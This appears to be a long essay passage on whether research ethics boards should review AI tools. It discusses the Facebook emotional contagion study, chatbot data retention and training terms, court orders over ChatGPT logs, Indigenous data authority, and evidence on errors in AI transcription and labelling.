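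Rules differ on whether boards should consider this kind of harm. The CIOMS guidelines allow a committee to waive consent for the reuse of stored data only if the research is important, would not be practicable without the waiver, and poses no more than minimal risk to the participants "or to the group to which the participant belongs". Canada tells researchers to consult First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities before reusing data that came from them, according to the Government of Canada's *Is Research Ethics Board (REB) review required?* The US exclusion of long-range effects, by contrast, suggests that such harm is outside a board's remit.

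The evidence also gives little reason to treat AI differently from other research methods. Researchers could find a genetic marker of addiction with ordinary statistics, and an insurer could misuse it in the same way. Such a study is risky because its data and its question are sensitive. An AI-assisted review of published articles on hospital food involves neither sensitive data nor a sensitive question.

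### Does anyone else look? Facebook and Cornell

The best-known study to escape independent review, a Facebook experiment, did not use AI. Facebook altered the news feeds of about 690,000 users for one week in January 2012, according to Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback*. An algorithm held back some posts that contained positive words, or some that contained negative words, and the researchers looked at what the users then wrote. People who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones, according to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of the social research textbook Bit by Bit. The researchers concluded that emotions can spread between users online.

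The results caused an outcry when the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published them in 2014. Critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had reviewed the ethics of the study. The authors held that accepting Facebook's data use policy amounted to informed consent. The journal then published an expression of concern but did not withdraw the paper.

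Two of the authors had worked on the Facebook study at Cornell University, including Jeffrey Hancock, a professor there. Cornell's board concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it had nothing to review. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reprints the university's explanation that Facebook had run the experiment independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. The Cornell researchers had taken part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped write the paper.

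That conclusion is understandable under the federal guidance on when an institution is "engaged" in research, which Duke University Health System (2026) sets out. An institution is generally engaged if its staff intervene or interact with participants, obtain their consent, or obtain identifiable private information about them. Initial discussions don't count, so a professor can help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people without bringing it before the university's board. WHO says Cornell regarded the work as analysis of data that someone else had already collected, which differs slightly from the account in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*.

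The Facebook study is good evidence that some research gets no independent review. Facebook said it had reviewed the study internally, and Retraction Watch quoted the journal's explanation that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. But the study had human participants. Under the University of Washington's worksheet, changing someone's social or virtual environment is an intervention, and Facebook changed what its users saw. If Hancock had altered the feeds himself, Cornell's board would have had a study to review. The study got no independent review because Facebook carried it out, so a rule that sent all university research with AI to a board would not have covered it.

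WHO's example with AI has a similar weakness. DeepMind, an AI company, obtained identifiable patient records from the UK's National Health Service without the patients' explicit consent, and no research ethics committee approved the project. Both parties said that patients had given implied consent. Because the records identified people, the ordinary tests would have supported an ethics review, but the parties bypassed it.

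In other cases, someone does check the study or control access to the data beforehand. At Duke, researchers may not decide for themselves that a study is exempt, and the board checks every exempt study for minimal risk, fair selection of participants and adequate privacy, even where federal rules do not require it. Canada exempts research on legally protected public records partly because a custodian already guards them. A British researcher who wants anonymised health data needs an agreement with whoever holds it. Oversight is weakest where nobody controls access to the data, as with posts copied from public websites, or where the company that holds the data also does the research. Nobody controls access to simulated respondents either, but a researcher who uses them has no one's data.

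### Why the reviewer need not be a board

Even where there is a gap, boards are not necessarily the right bodies to fill it. They would need to spot the problem, and WHO doubts that they can always judge whether someone could re-identify the people in a dataset. In the New Zealand case, a university ethics committee had approved the researcher's access to the X-rays. WHO says that the health service's current data governance rules would not allow the images to circulate as they did. A stricter rule from the data holder was the better safeguard in that case.

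WHO therefore thinks that studies on existing health data may need oversight even when they are exempt from board review. It suggests that data access committees, which decide who may use a dataset, or new specialised committees could provide it. If researchers want to combine datasets, WHO would have the overseeing body ask them to justify the scientific value of doing so and document the risk of re-identification. Where that risk is clear and the researchers cannot contact the people in the data, WHO says they should not use it.

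One weakness of this answer is that many of the committees it relies on do not exist yet. Until they do, an ethics board may be the only independent body available, and the University of Washington's policy is a workable stopgap. The policy requires board review when sensitive records leave a protected system, and lets an honest broker clear the other studies.

WHO also accepts that some uses of AI, such as a more sophisticated regression on an existing dataset, may not need review by a board or any other body, though researchers should make sure the results are accurate. If using AI were enough to require review, the board would have to review that regression as well as the psychiatrist's 5,000 notes.

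## What participants risk when AI tools handle their data

A researcher who summarises published articles has promised their subjects nothing. The researcher who interviewed forty nurses did make a promise, because her consent form told them who would have access to their words. If she gives the transcripts to an AI service, she may break that promise without noticing. This gives ethics boards their strongest reason to review AI instruments:

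1. Participants agreed that certain people would handle their data for a certain purpose.
2. Sending the data to an AI service adds a recipient and may add a purpose.
3. Boards are responsible for consent and confidentiality.
4. Boards should therefore review the decision to send the data.

The argument depends on what the consent form says. The nurses' form promised that only the researcher and one assistant would hear the recordings. A vaguer form might mention only "the research team", which still seems to exclude a software company. If the form had told the nurses about outside services, the researcher would not have broken a promise by using one.

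Uploading participants' data to an AI tool sends it to another recipient. In the Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers* (November 2026), Kamilla Kopec-Harding counts the upload as sharing if the tool runs on external servers, and advises British researchers not to use AI that their original ethical approval did not cover. *Guardrails and guidance*, from Transformation Partners, a body within Britain's National Health Service, similarly warns about tools that store or reuse transcripts outside the agreements researchers made with participants.

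Boards are clearly responsible for confidentiality, and in the American version of the nursing study, it is the only thing a reviewer checks. That responsibility doesn't settle how closely a board should examine AI tools. A board could read the terms of every tool or just ask which one the researcher plans to use. The choice depends on what different tools do with a transcript.

### A consumer chatbot

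A nurse might say in an interview that she resigned from a small cardiac ward after her manager hid a medication error. The researcher replaces her name with the code N17 but keeps the ward, the year and the error in the transcript, because they explain the resignation. Former colleagues could still recognise her. Kopec-Harding points out that in the UK, data with codes in place of identifiers are still personal data.

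The researcher pastes the transcript into a chatbot through her personal account and asks for the nurse's reasons for leaving. The company that runs the chatbot now has a copy. The table compares three companies' current consumer terms, based on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

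| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps a chat | Until the user deletes it | As long as Anthropic reasonably needs it, or until the user deletes it | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Whether it may train models on the chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user's setting allows it; de-identified data may stay in training systems for up to 5 years | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
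| What may remain after the user deletes the chat | Copies already de-identified and unlinked from the account; files saved separately | Models already trained on the chat, and training runs in progress | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to 3 years |

OpenAI and Anthropic generally delete a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, unless they need it longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic may also keep a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking its usage rules.

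Some privacy settings protect participants less than they appear to. If a researcher opts out of training on ChatGPT, the choice applies only to new conversations. If she then clicks the thumbs-up button under an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, including any interview transcript in it. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a sample of chats. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which includes interviews given in confidence.

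Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before an outside reviewer sees it. This protects the researcher's identity, but the text still mentions the cardiac ward and the hidden error. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic de-identifies the chats it keeps for training. Such measures can remove names and telephone numbers, but a story that identifies someone is much harder to detect.

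Suppose N17 withdraws from the study a month later and asks the researcher to erase her interview. The researcher can delete the chat, but N17 can't because the account isn't hers. If Anthropic has already trained a model on the chat, deleting it does not change the model. If a Google reviewer has seen the chat, Google may keep it for up to three years. Withdrawal has limits in ordinary research too, since nobody can recall a published article, but a consent form can explain those limits. With an AI tool, a company sets the limit, and N17 may not know the company is involved.

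Training probably does little harm to any one nurse, since a model is unlikely to repeat a single transcript from the vast amount of text used to train it. The better objection is that N17 agreed to help explain why nurses leave hospital work, not to help a company improve its product.

A company can also change its terms during a study. According to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would do so unless they opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide and extended storage to five years for those who allowed training. The new terms applied to new or resumed chats, so a researcher who reopened an old conversation to add another interview could have brought the earlier interviews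 under terms that no board had seen.

### Courts and search engines

Even careful users can't always control what happens to their chats. In 2025, during The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the court wanted to know whether the chats that users deleted held a disproportionate share of the evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted with alarm that the order covered even temporary chats.

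According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free and individual paid versions of ChatGPT, the Team version for small organisations, and most use of OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the university version, ChatGPT Edu. If N17 had withdrawn in June 2025 and the researcher had deleted the chat from her personal account, OpenAI would have had to keep it. If she had used an Edu account, OpenAI would normally have erased it within 30 days.

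OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The company still held some data from April to September 2025, though none from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It said only a small legal and security team could access this data.

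In the same litigation, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and again excluded the Edu and Enterprise versions, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

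Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifiers and a protective order on the use of the data were enough to protect privacy. Copyright lawyers bound by such an order have little interest in a cardiac nurse like N17, so the practical risk to her would be low. But the district judge also gave weight to the fact that ChatGPT users had provided their data voluntarily. A researcher who pastes in a transcript does so voluntarily, but the nurse did not agree to this unless her consent form covered the upload.

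Shared chats have exposed people more directly, because search engines have repeatedly listed the links that chatbot users create to send a conversation to somebody else. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew an option that made shared chats searchable (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Later that month, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search results had included more than 370,000 Grok chats and, earlier, over 4,500 ChatGPT chats. The Grok chats included medical questions and at least one password.

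In July 2026, conversations that users had shared from Claude appeared in search engine results. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that the exposed chats included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it gave search engines no list of shared chats and that users who share a conversation make it public. The links soon disappeared from the results, but many still worked for anyone who had them.

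The exposure affected only chats that users had chosen to share, and neither of Nolan's reports mentions a research interview. But the nursing researcher has an assistant, and the obvious way to show her how the chatbot sorted N17's answers is to send her a link to the chat. A board could prevent such exposure with one sentence in its advice to researchers.

### A university licence

If the researcher instead uses a chatbot that her university pays for, the company still receives the transcript, but on different terms. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company does not train on data from ChatGPT Edu by default, and eligible universities can choose to store data in certain regions, such as the UK or Canada. The university's administrators decide how long chats are kept. When the researcher deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless the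 law requires otherwise.

Microsoft similarly promises not to train its foundation models on what users enter into Copilot Chat, an assistant that many organisations provide through work accounts. But Microsoft logs their prompts and the answers, and the organisation's IT administrators can read the logs. This is a minor risk for most studies, but it would be more serious if N17's former hospital belonged to the same university and shared its administrators, because someone working for her old employer could then open the transcript.

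Copilot can also send a few words based on the prompt to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which handles data under separate terms. Microsoft does not link these searches to the user or the organisation, but a search for a particular ward and error could reveal a good deal even without anyone's name.

With a licence, the researcher can probably honour N17's withdrawal by deleting the chat and any uploaded files, but she needs to check whether the university has set a longer storage period. OpenAI stores files in a user's library separately from chats, and its backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days.

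Some researchers already make the licence a condition of their work. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), a study in which people helped design AI agents meant to represent their preferences, allowed only one AI model to process participants' data: Microsoft 365 Copilot, under a University College London subscription. The university had assurances about where Microsoft would store the data and that it would not train on them. The research team also wrote prompts that made participants harder to identify, warned them about including sensitive details, and decided not to share any of the data, which made the study somewhat less transparent.

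### A model on the researcher's own machine

The researcher could instead download an open model, one whose files the developer has published, and run it on her own laptop, so that nobody new receives the transcript. The model does not learn from the transcript unless she trains it further. She decides how long to keep the file, and if N17 withdraws, she can erase it along with any copies in the program's history and her backups. The remaining risk is that someone steals or hacks the laptop, which could also have happened before she used AI.

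A researcher who plans to use a local model needs to check that it actually runs on her computer. The ChatGPT application for Mac runs on a laptop, but according to OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?*, the files that users upload go to the cloud. A researcher could truthfully tell a board that she analyses transcripts "in an app on my laptop" while sending all the transcripts to OpenAI. A board would learn more by asking on its application form whether the tool would still work with the internet disconnected.

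If it would, the second step of the argument fails, because the researcher has not shared the data with anyone new or used it for a new purpose. A board concerned with confidentiality then has no more to review than if she had sorted the answers in a spreadsheet.

A study may use several tools, and the first may pose the greatest risk. *Perceptions of Nursing Undergraduates Regarding Their Clinical Placements* is an interview study that a research ethics committee in Las Palmas approved in August 2025. The researchers uploaded audio recordings to TurboScribe, an online transcription service, and deleted them from it afterwards. They then replaced the students' names with codes before using the AI features of ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing interviews. A board that asked only about AI in the analysis would have missed the upload of the students' voices, which are more identifying than the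 coded text.

### What participants think

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether participants mind AI handling their data. The closest recent studies either asked participants about something else or asked researchers instead.

In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), participants who knew their interviewer was an AI rated it above the midpoint on every attribute, including friendliness, clarity and impartiality. They found the interview about as acceptable as an ordinary survey, and more engaging in some respects. This suggests that many people don't object to AI as such. But people who enjoy an AI interview may still object to a company keeping the transcript for five years.

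Some researchers interviewed for *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) were uncomfortable that they couldn't verify what AI tools stored or whether companies trained on it, and some removed identifying details before using the tools. In *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2025), nearly all the researchers interviewed were open to trying AI in their analysis, but several worried about where the data would go. One suggested telling participants beforehand if AI would analyse what they said. Both are small interview studies, and researchers may worry more or less than participants do.

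People's own chatbot habits are not much of a guide either. Millions tell chatbots about their health and relationships, but they choose to do so and can delete the chat, whereas N17 did not choose to share the story of her resignation with a chatbot.

This gap matters because the US standard for consent depends on what a reasonable person would want to know, and surveys could help show whether that includes the name of an AI company. A useful survey would describe the same interview to three groups and vary only who or what processes it: a typist, an AI tool under a university licence, or a consumer chatbot that may train on it. If most people cared only about the chatbot, boards could limit disclosure to cases like it. Without such evidence, boards that insist on disclosure and researchers who assume nobody minds are both guessing.

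### Indigenous peoples' authority over their data

Many Indigenous peoples claim authority as communities over research that concerns them, in addition to each participant's right to consent. Teachers College, Columbia University, notes in its advice to researchers on AI tools that federally recognised tribes in the US are sovereign nations, and that their authority may extend to how researchers collect, store, analyse and share data about their citizens. Some tribes have their own review boards, and researchers need their approval as well as the university's.

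The college also cites the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which call for research data to bring collective benefit and for researchers to respect a community's authority over the data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

Suppose six of the forty nurses in an interview study worked at a clinic run by a tribal nation and described how families there care for the dying. Each nurse can agree to an interview, but none can agree on the nation's behalf to let a company keep descriptions of the nation's customs in a training dataset. Removing the nurses' names would not protect the nation, because the customs would still identify it. A university licence solves only part of the problem, because only the university has accepted the company's terms.

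Teachers College advises researchers to find out whether a tool keeps transcripts or trains on them, and whether the community must approve any later use of the data. If there is no tribal review board, it suggests consulting tribal leaders, elders, health or education departments, or organisations that represent the community before using AI. It urges particular caution with oral histories and traditional knowledge.

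If a company is allowed to train AI models on what a researcher uploads, an ordinary interview study could end up reusing a community's data without anyone planning it. In Canada, such reuse calls for consultation. Running a model on the researcher's own laptop would not remove the need to consult, because a community may care how researchers analyse and interpret its stories as well as where the files are. In these cases, a university board may help most by checking that the researcher has asked the people with the authority to decide.

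### Typists, approved tools and long forms

Critics of review reply that researchers have always used third parties, such as transcription firms and cloud storage, and few people think each of these needs an investigation. In some ways a typist is a greater risk than software, because a typist who lives near the hospital might recognise N17's voice and gossip about her.

Human and automatic typing services are comparable, which is a reason for ethics boards to ask about both. A Canadian nursing researcher had to go back to her board before hiring a typing service. It would be odd to ask less of her if the service were automatic.

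A firm that only does what the researcher asks also differs from one that uses the recordings for itself, a distinction courts in California are now considering. In August 2025 a plaintiff sued Otter.ai, whose software transcribes meetings, alleging that it recorded people without their knowledge and profited from the recordings. According to Michigan Public (2025), Otter's policy was that users gave explicit permission for training by ticking a box. But only the account holder ticks the box, and everyone else in the meeting may know nothing about it. A researcher with an Otter account could likewise permit training on recordings of forty nurses without their knowledge.

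Otter argued that it only provided a service at the account holder's direction. In a ruling reported in August 2026, the court let the main claims proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that this allegation allowed them to argue that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim of unauthorised computer access and some plaintiffs' claims that they had reasonably expected privacy. The court has not yet decided whether Otter broke the law.

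Similar cases are at an early stage. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a woman who phoned a restaurant and was told that the call would be recorded. She argues that the notice did not tell her that an AI company, SoundHound, would receive the conversation and use it to improve its models. A consent form that mentions only "audio recording" has the same weakness. Another suit concerns Granola, a notetaker that captures sound from the user's own computer, so other people on a video call see no sign of it.

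Plaintiffs who sued Google for building Gemini into Gmail and other services fared worse. In July 2026 a court dismissed their complaint because they could not name any personal information that Gemini had accessed or explain how it had harmed them. They have since amended the complaint. Study participants might face the same difficulty, since they would rarely find out what had happened to their transcripts. That is an argument for reviewing a study before it starts, when the board can act on a risk without proof of injury.

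Defenders of a lighter approach also argue that using an approved tool removes most of the risk. The evidence supports this for companies' use of the data. Neither the preservation order nor the order to hand over 20 million chats covered ChatGPT Edu, and OpenAI does not train on ChatGPT Edu data by default. If the university has a suitable licence and has already reviewed the company's terms, a board has little reason to review them again for an ordinary transcript.

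A licence doesn't make a tool acceptable for every study. Kopec-Harding warns that a university may approve a tool for some kinds of data but not for others, such as personal data or records held under a sharing agreement. An IT department that approves a tool has judged its security, but not whether using it fits what the nurses agreed to. If their consent form promised that only two people would have access, the researcher would break that promise by using even the most secure tool. The board therefore still has to check the tool against the form, but that takes one question and perhaps a minute.

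The last objection is that long consent forms inform nobody, because participants sign them without reading, and a paragraph on AI would make them longer still. There is some truth in this, and a form that reproduced a chatbot's terms of service would be useless. But the nurses need only a sentence, such as "A company will turn the recording into text, must delete it within 30 days and may not use it for anything else." Stating these limits is also more useful than naming the product, because the name tells people little and the product's terms may change.

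A consent form is useful even if nobody reads it, because it binds the researcher. If participants don't read the forms, consent protects them less than it appears to, and they depend more on someone else to check where their words will go.

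## Whether boards should judge the accuracy of AI analysis

A researcher who keeps every recording on her laptop can still get a nurse's words wrong. Suppose N17 says "I did report it" and the transcription program writes "I didn't report it". The nurse's privacy is intact, but readers of the article may conclude that she helped to hide a medication error.

Mistakes like this motivate another argument for reviewing AI instruments. Research with people has to be sound to be ethical, because an unsound study exposes them to risk for nothing. AI tools can make a study unsound in ways that are hard to see. Boards can find such faults before anyone takes part, so they should check how accurate the tools are.

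### What participants lose in an unsound study

Few people would dispute that a study's scientific value bears on whether it is ethical. The CIOMS guidelines treat scientific value as part of the justification for research with people, and the World Health Organization counts scientific validity among the ethical requirements for health research that uses AI, even when a study is exempt from review. The US approval criteria also support this view, because a study that can produce no knowledge has nothing to weigh against its risks.

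How much participants lose when a study is done badly depends on the risk they took. A patient who takes an experimental drug in a badly designed trial may suffer serious harm for nothing. A nurse whose interview is badly analysed loses an hour and runs a small risk that a former colleague will recognise her. She has some reason to feel cheated, but far less than the patient.

Some errors also don't make a study unsound. If 25 of the 40 nurses blame short staffing and a program misreads two of their responses, the researcher will still conclude that short staffing drives nurses away. Supporters of the argument need evidence that AI errors are large or lopsided enough to change researchers' conclusions.

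### Invented sentences and misheard words

The best-known transcription errors are sentences that nobody spoke. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short pieces of recorded interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to 1.4% of the pieces. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, but Whisper wrote that the boy had killed a number of people. The errors were more common in recordings with long pauses. They affected 1.7% of the pieces from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others.

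Koenecke and colleagues found 187 audio segments for which Whisper reliably invented text, but when they retested these in December 2023, only 12 still caused the problem. None of the 187 caused similar problems in five rival companies' services. This comparison favors the rivals a little, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and the rivals might fail on others.

In more recent results, the rate of invented text depends heavily on the recording. On standard English test sets, the newer models in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) invented text in roughly one sample in 10,000. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two models rarely did so with parliamentary speeches, but the rate reached 20% on noisier telephone calls. Every model in *HALAS* (2026), which used difficult audio, invented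 text in between 21% and 44% of the clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that one version of Whisper produced text for 40% of clips that contained no speech. These papers don't all measure invented text in the same way, so their figures are only roughly comparable. An interview in a quiet office should cause few such errors, but a phone interview with a nurse in a busy corridor could cause more.

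Misheard words are harder to fix. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, tested a variant of Whisper built to invent less text. They gave it about five minutes of clear speech from each of thirteen young British men with regional accents. They found only one error resembling an invention, a sentence that appeared twice, but about 10% of the text was wrong. "Bradford" became "Brazil", and "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". Once, the program skipped eleven seconds of speech. It also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out.

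Most of the errors were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 89% of these changed the meaning. Many produced nonsense that a careful reader would notice, but about a quarter of the substitutions changed the meaning while fitting the context and sounding like the original. By the paper's figures, that is about three per minute of speech, or nearly 200 per hour.

Comparing the transcript with the recording helps less than one might expect. Harrington and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people who had seen a transcript tended to hear what it contained. A researcher who reads "I didn't report it" while she listens may well hear those words even if the speaker said something else.

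Accents and audio quality explain some of the difference between tests. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, used Google's NotebookLM to transcribe twelve practice consultations between medical students and actors playing patients. It got wrong or omitted 3.3% of the words. That is a third of the rate in the British test, but each transcript of a roughly 14-minute consultation still contained around 19 errors that changed the meaning. On average, the program also credited 48 words to the wrong speaker. In an interview study, a program that made this mistake could attribute the researcher's suggestion to a nurse.

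Nolan and Burke made their transcripts in mid-2025 with a model that Google has since replaced, so a current model might do better. Accuracy also varied widely between tools. When they tried two other services on two of the consultations, the error rates were 4% for NotebookLM, 10% for AssemblyAI and 19% for Otter.ai.

### A false difference from a 96% accurate program

Nolan and Burke also found that the program got 7.2% of the actors' words wrong, but 1.9% of the students'. The gap may have come from where people sat or how they spoke. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly found that six commercial services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for others. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

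Uneven errors like these can do more damage than frequent ones. Suppose the nursing researcher surveys 2,000 nurses who have resigned, half from day shifts and half from night shifts, and asks them to explain in their own words why they left. In each group, 300 blame their workload, so the rate is the same for both. An AI program then labels the answers. It never wrongly marks an answer as blaming workload, but it misses some that do, and it misses more from night nurses, perhaps because they write shorter answers.

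| | Day nurses | Night nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers that blame workload | 300 | 300 |
| Answers blaming workload that the program misses | 20 | 60 |
| Answers the program labels as blaming workload | 280 | 240 |

The program makes 80 mistakes in 2,000 answers, so it is 96% accurate. But from the program's answers, the researcher finds that 28% of day nurses and 24% of night nurses left because of workload. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear only about 4% of the time, and most journals would accept the result as statistically significant. She might advise hospitals to concentrate on day shifts. If 40 of the errors had fallen in each group, both figures would have been 26% and she would have reported no difference.

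A quick check would probably not show the researcher that the AI makes more errors on the night nurses' answers than on the day nurses' answers. If she reread 100 answers from each group, she could expect to find about two errors in the day nurses' answers and six in the night nurses', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same thing can happen when there is a real effect to measure. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0 on a statistical scale. They compared three imaginary labellers, and the least accurate one gave the closest estimate, 0.62. It was 85% accurate and made its mistakes at random. The other two were both about 94% accurate, but one missed more side effects among treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed more among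 untreated patients, which gave 1.43.

### How the choice of model changes the finding

Real studies show the same effect. Yang and Wang used eight language models to rescore children's essays from a trial of reading lessons with about 5,500 young American pupils. The lessons appeared to work whichever model's scores were used, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, against 0.44 with the original scores from trained people. A second study, based on news items labelled by people, had found that Russian state television linked officials with good economic news more than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The people who labelled the news may also have made mistakes, but the models' results conflict, so they can't all be right.

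Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a tweet takes a side or whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using several versions of the instructions for each task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might pose, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test twice, once with human labels and once with a model's.

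GPT-4o, the best performer, still led to many wrong conclusions. When the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The average error rate across the two kinds of case was 31%. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that Baumann and colleagues got from random labels.

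Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the human labellers disagreed, which lowered these figures if, as is probable, those texts are also the hardest for a model. They also counted an error whenever a result crossed the threshold for statistical significance, even if the estimate had barely moved, which raised the figures. Results near that threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

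The wording of the instructions made little difference on average, but a dishonest researcher could still exploit it. By trying different models and wordings, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference in 94% of the cases where none existed, and in about 70% when they used only the seven best models. A reader who saw only the final choice of model and wording could not detect this.

Human labels protected best against false differences. With 100 human labels and no AI labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and AI labels without correction. However, a sample of 100 is too small to reveal most real differences. Statistical corrections that combine the two kinds of label also control false positives, but they can make researchers miss many more real effects.

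According to *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026), models already match or beat paid online workers on many fairly objective labelling tasks, though they struggle in specialised fields. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and probably make fewer labelling errors. But even a 95% accurate model can badly distort results if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out.

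The evidence therefore supports the second premise, that AI can make a study unsound without anyone noticing. But it is less useful to supporters of board review than it may appear, because many of the texts in the experiment were manifestos, news articles and tweets. A study of party manifestos can reach a false conclusion, but it has no participants who were put at risk for no benefit.

### Coding interviews, and whether to do it at all

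Interview studies do have participants, but there is less evidence about how accurately AI codes interviews, which means marking passages that belong to a theme. In *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs*, researchers had Anthropic's Claude code their interviews. The two interviewers checked its work line by line and found no wrongly coded passages. The full team then compared Claude's report with the transcripts and found no invented quotations. The report left out some relevant quotations, but the lead researcher thought others it included made similar points.

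This is encouraging, but the team was checking its own method, and the checkers had already seen Claude's codes. A stricter test would have people code the interviews without seeing Claude's codes, then compare the two sets. Omissions also matter more in interviews than in surveys. If one nurse in forty says her manager hid an error, that may be the most important passage in the study, and a program that looks for common themes could miss it.

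Some researchers object to using AI to code qualitative data, however accurate it is. In 2025 a group of qualitative researchers published a statement rejecting generative AI for reflexive analysis, in which the researcher's own interpretation is part of the method and she is expected to examine how her background shapes it. A former nurse might hear resignation in a remark that an economist would take as a complaint about pay, and she would discuss that in her article. On this view, a program can't do reflexive analysis because it has no background to examine.

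In its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab expects its members to avoid generative AI by default and to justify any use of it. The lab strongly questions using AI to synthesise insights, but accepts that it may be useful for writing code. It also asks how far anyone can trust findings that depend on a model its maker has since withdrawn.

Researchers on the other side reply that a program can suggest codes while a person does the interpreting, and that a researcher can reflect on its suggestions as she would on a colleague's. They can add that plenty of interview research is not reflexive. For example, a hospital can count how many of its nurses mentioned parking without examining anyone's background.

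A board has no good way to settle this dispute. Banning AI coding would impose one school's method on everyone else, and treating AI coding as equivalent to a person's reading would take the other side. The board can instead ask whether the researcher will do what she told the nurses she would do. If the consent form says that she will read and interpret each interview herself, she can't leave the reading to a program, whatever she thinks of reflexive analysis.

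### When an error reaches a participant

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins University study that an ethics board had approved. The researchers' literature search had missed reports from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage.

Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, cite Roche's death, which did not involve AI, to show what can happen when researchers don't review earlier work thoroughly. They warn that AI could make this problem worse if researchers rely on its output without checking it. They want researchers to tell the board when they have used a language model to prepare their documents and to take full responsibility for the contents.

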